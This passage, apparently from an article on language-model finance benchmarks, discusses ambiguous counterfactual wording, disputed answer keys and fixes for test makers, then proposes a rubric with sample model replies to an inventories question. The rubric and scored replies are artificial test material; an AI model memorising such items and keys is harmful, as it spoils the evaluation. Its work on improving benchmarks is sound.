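| 2022 | 3 | (2,247.35 / 2,156.85)^(1/3) − 1 | 0.0138 |

The published answer, 3.005, is based on three years of growth (2022, 2023 and 2024). Guo and colleagues use the question as an example of poor calculation and fault the model for counting two years, although the English wording allows that reading.

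The two financial experts made no mistakes on either calculation task, perhaps because the original Chinese is clearer or because they shared the test makers' conventions. A model tested on the English wording may not have the same advantage.

Counterfactual questions are especially prone to this fault because the assumption adds another phrase that people can read in two ways. If GPT-5 lost the point on an extra 5% of the counterfactual questions because of ambiguous wording, that alone would explain nearly all of the gap between its counterfactual and ordinary scores.

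Long answer keys leave more room for dispute. In the newsletter theagenticanalyst, a former hedge fund analyst claims that 163 of FrontierFinance's 220 answer keys contain a fault. The analyst competes with FrontierFinance's makers, and nobody seems to have independently confirmed the faults, though the newsletter's counts of questions and criteria match those of Zhang and colleagues. According to the analyst, 191 of the 199 criteria for a question about Norwegian Cruise Line reproduce a single debt model, including its arbitrary assumptions. If that is right, a language model that made different but equally defensible assumptions would fail nearly all of those criteria.

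Test makers can catch many faults before testing any model by having two people work out each answer from the question alone and write down the base, period and unit they used. If their answers differ, the question needs rewording. "Suppose operating cash flow in 2024 had been 21% higher than the reported figure" would fix the Sichuan Expressway question, and "from 2021 to 2024" would fix the one about CSI Solar. For a test already in use, the scorer can accept each reasonable reading, or publish the results with and without the doubtful questions.

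### A rubric for one question

The following rubric gives up to two points per reply, one for the number and one for how the model handles the premise.

| | Hypothetical wording | Figure asserted as fact |
|---|---|---|
| Number (1 point) | The main answer matches the premise answer | The main answer matches the source answer |
| Handling (1 point) | The model uses the premise without objecting to it | The reply states that the table has a different figure |

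Here are five possible replies to the inventories question, with a tolerance of 1%. The last two columns give the points for each wording.

| Reply | Matches | Flag? | Abstains? | Hypothetical | Asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "−30,000" | Premise | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| "−30,000; the table gives 133,682 for 2019" | Premise | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| "−29,253" | Source | No | No | 0 | 1 |
| "The table gives 133,682, not 132,935, so the change is −29,253" | Source | Yes | No | 0 | 2 |
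| "Missing relevant data, unable to calculate answer" | None | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The third reply gets a point under the asserted wording because its number is right, although the user still believes the wrong inventory figure. A scorer who considers silent substitution unacceptable could award that point only when the reply also flags the wrong figure.

A model that gives the first reply to both wordings earns two of the four points, as does a model that always gives the fourth reply. A model that always gives the second reply earns three points, which seems fair because it misjudges the wording but always keeps the user informed. To earn all four points, a model has to give the first or second reply to the hypothetical and the fourth reply when the user asserts the figure as fact.
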